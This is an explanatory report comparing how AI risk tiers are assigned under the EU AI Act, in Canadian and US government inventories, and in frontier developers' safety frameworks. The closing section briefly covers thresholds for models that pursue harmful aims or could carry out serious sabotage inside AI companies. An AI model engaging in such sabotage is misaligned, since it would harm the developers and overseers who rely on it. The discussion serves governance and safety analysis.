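In *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, the related non-profit appliedAI Institute for Europe later classified 628 German AI start-ups under the final Act, but before the 2026 draft guidelines. It could not settle on a tier for 69. Of the other 559, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had transparency duties and 48.3% were low-risk.

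| Study | What it counted | Legal text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| appliedAI | 106 systems in company departments | Drafts from 2021 and 2022 | 18% high-risk, 40% unclear |
| Hauer and colleagues | Products and projects on a German platform | 2021 draft | About 30% regulated |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe | 628 start-ups | Final Act | 25.4% of 559 high-risk, 69 unclassified |

These figures measure different things. "Regulated" may be a broader category than "high-risk". If it includes systems with only transparency duties, the start-up figure comparable to 30% is 51.7%, the total for the high-risk and transparency groups.

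The share of systems rated high-risk depends heavily on which systems a study includes. In the 2023 study, nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, while none of the 14 in marketing and sales were. A sample with more recruitment tools would have had a higher share even if the assessors had applied the same standard. Among the start-ups, high-risk systems were concentrated in fields such as healthcare and transport.

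The high-risk share also depends on whether companies or AI uses are counted. The start-ups had 2,451 AI uses between them, or about four each, and the institute gave each company the tier of its riskiest use. If every start-up had four uses and each use independently had a 7% chance of being high-risk, about 25% of the start-ups would have at least one high-risk use. But a company's uses tend to resemble each other, so the actual share of high-risk uses is probably above 7%, though it could be well below 25%.

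In 2021 the Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. One of the main conclusions of the appliedAI Institute for Europe's study is that this estimate doesn't hold for German start-ups. That conclusion is weakened by a difference in units, since the Commission's estimate was about applications and the institute's figure is about companies, so both could be right.

The institute also left out the Article 6(3) exception, because there was no guidance on how to apply it. A start-up whose only listed use is a narrow procedural task would count as high-risk in the study, even though it might legitimately claim the exception. This raises the study's high-risk count by an unknown amount.

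Finally, the studies handled unclear cases differently. Between 23% and 34% of the 628 start-ups would be high-risk, depending on how many of the 69 unclassified ones were. That range is much narrower than the earlier one of 18% to 58%. The final Act may be clearer than the drafts, but the method of classification could also explain the difference. A start-up with one clearly high-risk use is classified as high-risk even if its other uses are unclear, and the institute's reviewers chose the "most reasonable" tier when they disagreed.

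In 2023, appliedAI's doubts mostly concerned the wording of the law. It couldn't tell, for example, whether predictive maintenance software is a safety component when it isn't part of the machine it monitors, or whether a company legally required to look for money laundering does so "on behalf of" a public authority. With the start-ups, missing facts were a bigger problem. appliedAI couldn't classify one battery analysis platform without knowing whether it performed a safety function and where customers would use it.

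One team's doubt about how to classify a system doesn't prove that several teams would disagree, since they might all resolve it the same way. But the 2023 study contains a hint of disagreement. appliedAI assumed that companies would tend to choose the high-risk tier when unsure, to be safe, but European institutions told it that most of the unclear systems could fall into the lower tier. appliedAI asked the institutions to classify the unclear cases themselves and raised the question of whether different people would agree. Comparing their answers would have been a very useful test of consistency.

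### Language models as assessors

For the start-up study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe used language models for the initial classification. A model with web search collected descriptions of each company's AI uses. Five models from different developers then classified every use with the same prompt, written by the institute's lawyers and AI experts, and the institute took the majority result. Two human reviewers checked this result and could overrule it.

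The vote matched the final tier for 501 of the 559 start-ups, or 89.6%. The errors were very uneven:

| Final tier after review | Vote: high-risk | Vote: transparency | Vote: low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk (142) | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency (147) | 6 | 140 | 1 |
| Low-risk (270) | 49 | 2 | 219 |

The models put 197 start-ups in the high-risk tier, and the reviewers moved 55 of them down, which cut the high-risk share from 35% to 25%. Although the models were nearly 90% accurate, they overstated the number of high-risk start-ups by more than a third.

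The 89.6% figure may be too high because the reviewers saw each machine label before deciding whether to accept it, which makes agreement more likely than if they had classified the system from scratch. They never moved a start-up up into the high-risk tier. The models may have caught every high-risk system, or the reviewers may have checked systems already labelled low-risk less carefully. Blind review of even 50 cases would help show which explanation is right. The institute chose not to use stricter methods because it wanted an exploratory overview, and it does not report how often the two reviewers agreed with each other.

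*Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), a study of AI in phones and wearable devices, found errors in the opposite direction. A language model agreed with two of the researchers on the tier of 85% of uses. In the remaining 15%, it rated uses as low-risk that the researchers considered high-risk, including some that involved vulnerable groups or critical infrastructure. A compliance expert confirmed that the model was wrong in these cases but inspected only the disagreements, so any mistakes that the model and the researchers shared would have gone unnoticed.

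Models can also invent details that are missing from a description. The prompt in *ExploreGen* (2024) has the model expand a brief description of a use into a hypothetical AI system, then classify that system. This is reasonable for exploring possible uses of a technology, but a real product's tier would then depend partly on details the model made up. The Delft participants similarly had to imagine what their one-line descriptions left out.

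In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 339 scenarios, each designed to fit one of four tiers. They tested whether a second, smaller model could identify the intended tier using relevant articles of the Act. Its F1 scores were 0.87 for prohibited systems, 0.85 for high-risk, 0.65 for limited-risk and 0.45 for minimal-risk. F1 combines the share of a tier's scenarios that the model finds with the share of its assignments to that tier that are correct. The model correctly classified only 29% of the minimal-risk scenarios, and it assigned the limited-risk tier far too often.

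The high scores at the top are weak evidence that a classifier would work on real product descriptions. The first model wrote its prohibited scenarios from the text of Article 5, and one of them describes "a hidden-audio influence platform" that nudges shoppers without their awareness. A vendor would be unlikely to describe its own product that way. A classifier could do well on such scenarios by recognising the Act's vocabulary, and then fail on a brochure advertising "immersive in-store sound".

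The correct answers are uncertain too, because each scenario is labelled with the tier its writer was asked to write for. Davvetas and colleagues say that legal experts still need to validate the data. They also defined limited risk partly by Article 10, which sets data governance rules for high-risk systems. A model that applied the Act more accurately might therefore score worse on some scenarios.

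Other researchers have trained classifiers specifically for the task. Weinzierl, Zilker and colleagues (2024), in *How Risky is my AI System?*, built one into a web application that shows users how parts of a system's description affected the predicted tier. Users found that this helped them understand the result. A vendor could also use it to work out which phrases to remove from a description to get a lower tier.

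A more recent test, *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), asked AI assistants questions about the Act, including whether a system that removes duplicates for a listed use is high-risk. This tests knowledge of the rules more than the ability to apply them to a product. Even so, the answer key included a disputed point: in answering a question about the Act's risk categories, assistants that mentioned "limited risk" were expected to add that this is not a legal definition.

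The earlier studies used models that are now old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But better models still can't supply facts missing from a description, or settle what "materially influence" means before a court does.

### Shared tools and shared errors

Two companies that enter the same description into the same tool should get the same tier, but this agreement is trivial. If all the start-ups had relied on the five-model vote, 49 companies that the reviewers considered low-risk would have prepared for the high-risk duties, and comparing their results with one another would not have revealed the problem.

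Using several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose five models each choose correctly between two tiers 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right 94% of the time. If they all fail on the same systems, the majority will be right only 80% of the time, even though every vote will be unanimous. The institute's five models used the same prompt and descriptions, so a mistake in either could cause errors in all of them.

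Companies that understand the law in the same way can still assign different risk tiers if they use different classification tools. For example, if one firm's tool rates 10% of systems too high, another's rates 15% too low, and the errors fall on different systems, the two firms would disagree on a quarter of all systems.

A shared tool also can't stop companies from describing similar products differently, as the two CV firms did. Developers of these tools could test for this by having several people describe the same product and checking how often the tier changes. That would measure the reliability of the whole process, including the descriptions people write.

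Shared tools still have advantages, because a mistake in a common questionnaire is easier to find and correct than separate mistakes by a hundred legal teams. The researchers could trace the split over the robot to the Delft tree's first question because anyone could read that question. A tool that records every answer lets an auditor trace problems in the same way, provided that somebody compares its results with careful judgments made without it.

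### Testing firms on the same cases

There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 in which several companies or law firms classified the same systems under the final Act. Testing law firms would be particularly informative, because many providers will rely on their advice and one firm's interpretation of the Act can determine the tier of dozens of products.

Much of the material for such a test already exists. appliedAI put its 106 systems in a public database, and Hauer and colleagues released their raw data and classifications. A researcher could ask twenty firms to classify a selection of these systems, including both clear and unclear cases, and to record their answer to each classification question.

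At least some of the firms should start from a product demonstration and the vendor's manual instead of a finished summary, so that they have to describe the system themselves, as a provider does.

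## Public agencies that rate their own AI systems

Companies rarely publish the tiers they give their own systems, but Canada and the United States require federal agencies to do so. Canadian departments fill in a scored questionnaire, while American agencies apply a written definition. Most systems in both countries have only one rating, but a few tools appear twice in the US inventories.

### Canada's questionnaire

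The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated decision system. Departments must also publish the results and update them when the system changes. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, those that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

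The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its version of May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. It turns the answers into a level in four steps:

1. Add up the points for the risk questions. This is the raw impact score, with a maximum of 169.
2. Add up the points for consultations and other safeguards. This is the mitigation score, with a maximum of 77.
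3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, take 15% off the raw impact score. Otherwise leave it unchanged.
4. Divide the result by 169 and look up the level.

| Level | Score | Peer review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | None | Can be automated | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Can be automated | None |
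| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | By a person | Head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | More experts expected | By a person | Treasury Board |

The last two columns follow the directive's original version. Osler, a Canadian law firm, adds that staff training and contingency plans also depended on the level. Some duties, including legal consultation, monitoring and providing a way to challenge decisions, apply at every level.

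Suppose a department builds a system that sorts benefit applications by how closely staff should check them.

| Risk area | Maximum | This system |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 55 | 28 |
| **Raw impact score** | **169** | **90** |

The raw score is 90/169, or 53%, which is Level III. If the department scores 61 for mitigation, it has 79% of the maximum and gets no deduction. If it scores 62, it has just over 80%, so its impact score falls by 15% to 76.5/169, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II. Under the original directive, a person would then no longer have to make the final decision.

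The deduction for mitigation changes the level only for raw scores of 44 to 49, 86 to 99 and 128 to 149, which are about a quarter of all possible scores. A department in one of these ranges has a good reason to look for one more safeguard, or to describe an existing one generously.

The treatment of missing information is more worrying. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for safeguards, because an unknown safeguard earns no points, but for risks it means that knowing less can lower a department's score. A second department with the same benefits system that couldn't answer risk questions worth six points would score 84, or just under 50%, and be placed in Level II without any deduction. Departments do repeat the assessment before the system goes live, when they should know more than they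 did at the design stage.

Some questions also leave a lot to the assessor's judgement. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) criticises a set of four-level impact answers that combine several rights, such as equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy, in one variable. An assessor thinking mainly about privacy could choose "moderate" where a colleague thinking about equality chose "very high".

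### What the published assessments can show

Departments publish their answers as well as their scores, so outsiders can check the arithmetic. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that manages employment insurance work lists a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The tool gets no deduction and is rated Level I, which requires no peer review or notice.

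It is harder to find out why a department chose an answer. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of Canada's system for triaging visa applications, examines that system's assessment alongside Reddit discussions. The study reports that only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long explanation, so the assessment contains little about how officers use the system or whom it affects.

There seems to be no published study that compares the scores different departments gave to similar systems. Canada's AI Register, a separate public list, doesn't provide that comparison either. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register, from 42 institutions, and found little information about staff discretion, training or uncertainty. The register fields listed in the paper cover users, capabilities, data and vendors, but not impact levels.

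A researcher could start by comparing the published assessments of triage tools question by question. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* describes how the questionnaire has changed over the years, so the researcher would have to rescore older assessments or compare only those that used the same version. Even then, some of the difference in scores would be justified, because a visa application and an insurance claim have different stakes.

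### The American "high-impact" label

US agencies, apart from the Defense Department and the intelligence services, publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the rules, combines these inventories into one file. Under OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, each agency decides which of its uses are "high-impact".

A use is high-impact if its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six things. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a law firm's summary, lists them:

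- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources

OMB presumes that certain uses, such as biometric identification and medical diagnosis, are high-impact, but an agency can decide that its own use doesn't meet the definition. The agency then labels the use "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact" and gives a written reason. The AI Act similarly lists high-risk uses and allows exceptions under Article 6(3). The label matters because agencies must test a high-impact use before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and offer appeals where appropriate.

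The 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, had two labels, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", and an AI use could have either, both or neither. M-25-21 merged them into one. In the IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, expected the change to make classification easier because agencies make only one determination.

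Accounts differ on how much the test changed. The phrase "principal basis" appears in both the 2024 definition and the 2025 wording. The 2024 rules on presumed uses had a broader phrase, "control or significantly influence", which Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) contrasts with the 2025 wording. In 2024, an agency official who worked from the list of presumed uses could easily have applied a lower threshold than one who worked from the definition.

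### How the shares differ between agencies

The consolidated 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries, of which 445 (12%) are labelled high-impact. In 2024 the two older labels together covered 16.5% of entries. The agency shares below come from FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact,’* which used the agencies' 2025 inventories. The breakdown by type of work comes from Brookings. HHS is the Department of Health and Human Services.

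| Agency | Uses reported | High-impact | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | About 365 | 59% | 45% health and medical |
| Justice | About 315 | 36% | 54% law enforcement |
| Homeland Security (DHS) | About 240 | 23% | 36% law enforcement |
| HHS | Nearly 450 | Under 1% | 20% health and medical |
| NASA | 425 | 0.2% | Mostly research and development |

The VA alone accounts for 215 of the 445 high-impact uses. Without it, the government-wide share would be about 7%.

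Agencies' missions explain some of these differences. NASA told FedScoop that most of its AI is still in research because safety standards for human spaceflight are so strict. The gap between Justice and Homeland Security roughly matches the difference in their law enforcement uses. Justice has about 0.67 high-impact uses for every law enforcement use, and Homeland Security has about 0.64. The comparison is crude, since not every high-impact use involves law enforcement, but it gives no sign that one department is much stricter than the other.

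The same calculation for health gives 1.3 at the VA and 0.02 at HHS. The VA runs hospitals, whereas much of HHS's work is research, regulation and funding, so a large gap is reasonable, but probably not one of this size. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* lists patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment among the uses presumed to be high-impact, yet HHS reported 89 health and medical uses and only two high-impact uses of any kind. The VA seems to read the label broadly, since GovExec (2026) lists a call-centre voice bot among the VA's high-impact uses.

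Reporting rules also affect the share of uses rated high-impact. NASA reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, mainly because it began to include research projects. Without NASA, the government's high-impact share in 2025 would have been 14%. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies list an off-the-shelf commercial product individually only if its use is high-impact. An agency that uses commercial chatbots for ordinary office work therefore lists fewer lower-impact uses than one that built its own, which raises its high-impact share.

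### Similar tools with different labels

The best evidence of inconsistency comes from pairs of similar tools. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) linked entries across the 2023, 2024 and 2025 releases and found several such pairs.

PATTERN is a tool that scores a prisoner's risk of reoffending. Two parts of the Justice Department listed it in 2025. The Office of Justice Programs labelled it high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons, which holds the prisoners, did not. Both had labelled it rights-impacting in 2024. A difference in use could justify different labels, but one would expect the Bureau to assign the higher one.

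In 2024, the VA gave the same labels to two lines of ultrasound equipment, the Vivid iq and the Vivid E80/E90/E95. In 2025, it described the same output for both but rated only the Vivid iq as high-impact, and neither entry explained why. Both ratings came from the same department, so differences between departments may well be larger.

DHS and HHS gave different ratings to AI uses that involve reviewing written applications. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of DHS, labelled its résumé-screening tool high-impact. HHS plans to have AI read scholarship essays from future nurses and make the "first cut at scoring", and it labelled that use neither high-impact nor presumed high-impact. This comparison is looser because one tool is for jobs and the other for scholarships, but both affect who gets an opportunity from the government.

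Some similar-looking tools may deserve different labels. HHS gave the high-impact label to a tool that uses computer vision to check the identity of adults who apply to take in an unaccompanied child. Customs and Border Protection, part of DHS, decided that facial matching at airline check-in was not high-impact because travellers can decline it. If travellers can decline in practice, a mistake at check-in should do much less harm than a mistake about a child's sponsor.

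Agencies also relabelled some tools between 2024 and 2025. Das and colleagues matched 272 uses labelled rights- or safety-impacting in 2024 with their 2025 entries, and 228 (84%) were labelled high-impact in 2025. This comparison is the closest the inventories come to a repeat rating, though both the rules and the administration had changed in between. Agencies moved 16 of the other 44 uses to the "presumed" label and 28 straight to "not high-impact". They didn't have to give a reason for those 28, and gave none for 18 of them.

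A tool's risk rating can depend on how the agency describes it, as one HHS case shows. In 2024 the department had a tool that triaged reports about the safety of children released from its care and recommended which to read first. In 2025 it listed a very similar tool under a different title, with no mention of prioritising, and decided it was not high-impact. If the tool no longer ranks the reports, the lower label may be correct, but it is unclear from the inventory whether the software changed or only the wording.

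### The dispute over "principal basis"

Many of the reasons agencies give for a lower label depend on the phrase "principal basis". Das and colleagues found 109 written justifications for the "presumed" label, but only 69 distinct texts among them. All 32 from the Justice Department used the same sentence, which only restates the definition in the negative. DHS applied similar reasoning to ELITE, a Palantir tool that generates leads. According to FedScoop, DHS argued that the tool's outputs are only addresses in a standard format and so aren't a principal basis for any significant decision.

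Critics think this lets agencies exempt almost any system with a person at the end of the process. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that DHS's reliance on human review rests on a fallacy. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, said it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision.

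*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, considered some agencies "overly cautious" for treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. In August 2026, OPM advised agencies that several hiring uses, including evaluating applicants, are generally not high-impact. On OPM's reading, an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result.

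OPM reasonably argues that an official who carefully reviews a tool's shortlist has made the decision. But an agency has to label the tool before it knows how carefully busy staff will review the shortlist. In its draft, the European Commission takes the opposite position to OPM on candidate-ranking tools. If agencies follow OPM's advice, the share of tools labelled high-impact may fall in the next inventory even if the tools don't change.

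### How reliable the inventories are

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2023 that 15 of the 20 AI inventories it reviewed had incomplete or inaccurate data. In a separate review, GAO recommended that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) add steps to verify the entries in its inventory. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that by February 2026 GAO had found the required information in DHS's latest inventory. This shows progress on completeness, though not necessarily on accuracy. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that the department still falls short of even minimal transparency standards.

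Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed uses that agencies labelled high-impact lacked some required information about managing risk. Many of the gaps were in entries from the VA, which used the label most. The VA submitted 94 of the 102 deployed high-impact entries with nothing under potential impacts, and it filled in most of its risk-management answers after the April 2026 deadline.

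Agencies also change labels between yearly releases. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that in July 2026 DHS lowered the label of a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed for the tool. DHS also raised the label of one airport screening tool. Even an unchanged label may not carry the same requirements everywhere, because the department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement in DHS's AI policy, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026).

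### A score or a definition

The Canadian form is easier to check than the American label because a reader can find which questions led two departments to different levels. Two American agencies can agree on every fact about a tool and still disagree about "principal basis", and a reader often has only a stock sentence to work from. Nobody has measured whether the Canadian approach is more reliable.

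Canada also avoids much of the argument about human review, because its directive covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them. Friedler prefers a similar test. Das and colleagues found that agencies in the US inventory had labelled almost half of their triage tools high-impact. For the rest, a person still makes each final decision, but the tool has already influenced which cases are approved quickly and which are examined closely.

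The form's weakness is that it adds unlike things together. The impact area, which covers rights, health, economic interests and whether a decision can be reversed, is worth 52 of the 169 points, slightly less than the data area's 55. A system with the maximum score for impact and zero elsewhere would reach only 31%, or Level II. A single serious effect on someone's health or liberty is enough to meet the American definition, provided that the system's output is a principal basis for the decision.

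Canada could fix this and keep the arithmetic by setting a minimum of Level III for any system with a very high impact on a person's rights or health. The level would then depend more on a few answers, so departments would need worked examples of what counts as "very high".

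## How frontier AI developers define their capability thresholds

Frontier AI developers set their own capability thresholds in their frontier safety frameworks, whereas a Canadian department fills in the government's questionnaire and an American agency applies OMB's definition. Two developers can therefore follow their frameworks faithfully and still treat the same capability differently.

### A shared duty to set thresholds

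At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each was to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. Each company could choose whether to define its thresholds by what a model can do, by an estimate of the risk or by other factors.

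Measure 4.1 of the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to set measurable risk tiers, normally based on what models can do, and to justify them. At least one tier must be above what the model has already reached. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Every signatory must consider four risks: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The Code doesn't specify how high any tier should be, so a signatory can set a tier too high even if it is measurable and well explained.

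California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must cover the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this roughly as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, but developers decide how capable a model has to be before such an incident becomes a serious possibility.

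Lawmakers borrowed much of this from the companies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research centre, describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This probably helps explain why the laws leave the companies' tiers unchanged.

The companies' definitions of serious harm start well above California's, so a model that could help someone kill 200 people might meet California's definition but neither company's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no figures. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and leaves statutory definitions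 to separate compliance documents.

OpenAI also has a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which has risk tiers for the Code's four risks. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document has tiers for harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. Any statement of an OpenAI model's tier therefore has to specify the document.

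### Three frameworks side by side

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, with version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, and the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025. OpenAI may soon replace its version. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company considered the framework a poor fit for the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the framework's top cybersecurity threshold in September.

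| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological and chemical weapons** | | | |
| Number of thresholds | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Lower or only threshold | Significant help to make or obtain weapons with catastrophic potential, and to deploy them | Meaningful help that enables someone to create a known threat | Help that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Assumed user | Basic technical background, such as a science degree | Basic relevant technical background | Low to medium resources |
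| Higher threshold | Replaces a scarce world-class specialist for a well-funded team | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or does all the practical work unaided | None |
| Baseline | Lower: none stated. Higher: for example, the best AI models of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | No fixed year |
| **Cyberattack** | | | |
| Number of thresholds | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Lower or only threshold | None | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
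| Assumed user | None | None specified | None specified |
| Higher threshold | None | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out novel attacks | None |
| Baseline | None | Existing bottlenecks, with 2021 tools as the general reference | No fixed year |
| **Automated AI research** | | | |
| Number of thresholds | 1, with two routes | 2 | 2 |
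| Thresholds | Replaces all its researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles | Acts like a good engineering assistant for every researcher; higher, improves itself recursively | Substantially speeds up AI progress; separately, automates any Google team that works on improving AI |
| Assumed user | The company itself | The company itself | The company itself |
| Baseline | The expected rate of progress and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | 2024 | Historical rates |

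The number of thresholds in a framework is a poor guide to its strictness. OpenAI uses the same two levels, High and Critical, in each domain, while Anthropic lists separate abilities and has concluded that they "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Anthropic used to number its tiers as AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In 2023 an ASL described both models and safeguards, from October 2024 it described only safeguards, and Anthropic now uses the term only for protections on existing models. "ASL-3" therefore means different things in Anthropic's documents from 2023 and 2026.

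### Biological and chemical weapons

The three developers define their thresholds most similarly here. All of them worry about a model that lets a fairly ordinary person do something that used to require an expert, but they attach different conditions to that idea.

The thresholds differ in how many steps the help must cover. OpenAI's High threshold covers help that enables a novice to create a known threat. Anthropic's covers significant help both to create or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage and to deploy it. If a model helped a novice create such a weapon but not deploy it, OpenAI's threshold would apply, but an assessor at Anthropic could argue that theirs did not. That argument might fail, since help with the harder part could count as significant help with the whole.

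Google DeepMind instead bases its threshold on expected harm, which combines how bad an event would be with how likely it is. The assessor has to estimate how many people would try to cause the harm, how often they would succeed and how much the model would change that. Privacy officers already find likelihood hard to rate in a DPIA, and AI assessors have far less experience to base their ratings on.

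The baseline is the level of help that people would have without the new model. If developers compared each model with whatever was already on the market, the help available could grow a lot in small steps without any single model adding much. Fixing the baseline to a particular year prevents this, but the choice of year still matters. Suppose that on a harmless practice task novices succeed 10% of the time with the tools of 2021, 16% with the AI models of 2023 and 30% with a new model. The gain is 20 percentage points against the 2021 baseline and 14 against the 2023 one, so a threshold of 15 points would be met only with the earlier baseline. None of the three frameworks gives a number of that sort. They use the words "meaningful" and "significantly" instead, much as the AI Act uses "materially".

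The developers' higher thresholds assume different users. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can complete the whole practical process without human intervention. Anthropic's threshold assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The team lacks only a specialist who could lead the work, and there are only a few hundred such specialists in the world. A model meets this threshold if it can replace that specialist and the result could be at least as bad as COVID-19. A model that made those specialists much more productive but couldn't replace them might therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

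The safeguards differ even more than the wording. Under its framework, OpenAI halts further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of uses, and to give policymakers recommendations on detection and response. The same finding at this level could therefore lead OpenAI to stop development and Anthropic to extend its existing filters.

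### Cyberattacks

OpenAI has two capability thresholds for cyberattacks, Google DeepMind has one, and the table in Anthropic's policy has no row for them. A model with exceptional hacking skills could therefore be in OpenAI's highest tier but have no cyber tier under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic wouldn't necessarily release such a model without protection, because it describes the policy as one part of its approach to safety, and the threats in the table are a minimum for its risk reports.

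OpenAI's cyber thresholds leave room for disagreement. What counts as a "reasonably hardened" target depends on the state of defences, which changes from year to year. The Critical level requires working exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened systems, and a team that found them in eight systems could disagree about whether that is enough. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI describes the test more simply as whether the model, given suitable tools and access, can discover unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing every step. This version doesn't mention severity levels, so two assessors using different versions might apply slightly different tests.

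Where OpenAI sets its cybersecurity threshold affects more than cyber risk. Of its three High thresholds, only the one for cybersecurity lists safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that pursues harmful aims of its own, among its requirements. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, praised the document's clearer structure but expressed moderate concern about the thresholds, and singled out the cybersecurity one partly for this reason. If OpenAI set that threshold too high, it would also delay those safeguards for models used widely inside the company.

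Anthropic addresses misalignment directly, with a threshold that depends partly on how an AI system is used. The threshold applies when people rely heavily on a system that has access to sensitive assets and is capable enough to plausibly carry out serious sabotage. Anthropic expects this to concern mainly AI companies that use their own models in research. Two companies with identical models could therefore correctly reach different answers about whether the threshold applies, if one lets the model write and run training code and the other only lets it answer questions. Unlike most of the differences so far, this one comes from how the system is used.

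### Automated AI research

All three companies have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, and these appear to be their most precise thresholds. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024. Anthropic's equivalent is a doubling of the rate of progress, which would reduce the same twenty weeks to ten. A company that produced a new generation every seven weeks would meet Anthropic's speed criterion but not the one for OpenAI's Critical level, although it could well have reached OpenAI's High level.

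Doubling the rate of progress more than doubles a year's gain. Anthropic explains this with a baseline year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, one year brings two years' progress, and because the gains multiply, the total is 9 × 9, or 81 times. By the same arithmetic, five years' progress in one year would be a gain of about 59,000 times.

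The two thresholds also have different reference points. OpenAI measures progress against 2024. Anthropic requires progress at double the rate it would have expected and double the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the change and that progress will speed up further. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if progress is steady or slowing, even when the company estimates that progress would be far slower without AI. Its reasoning is that other obstacles may continue to cancel out AI's help. AI could therefore take over a large share of a company's research without changing its published tier.

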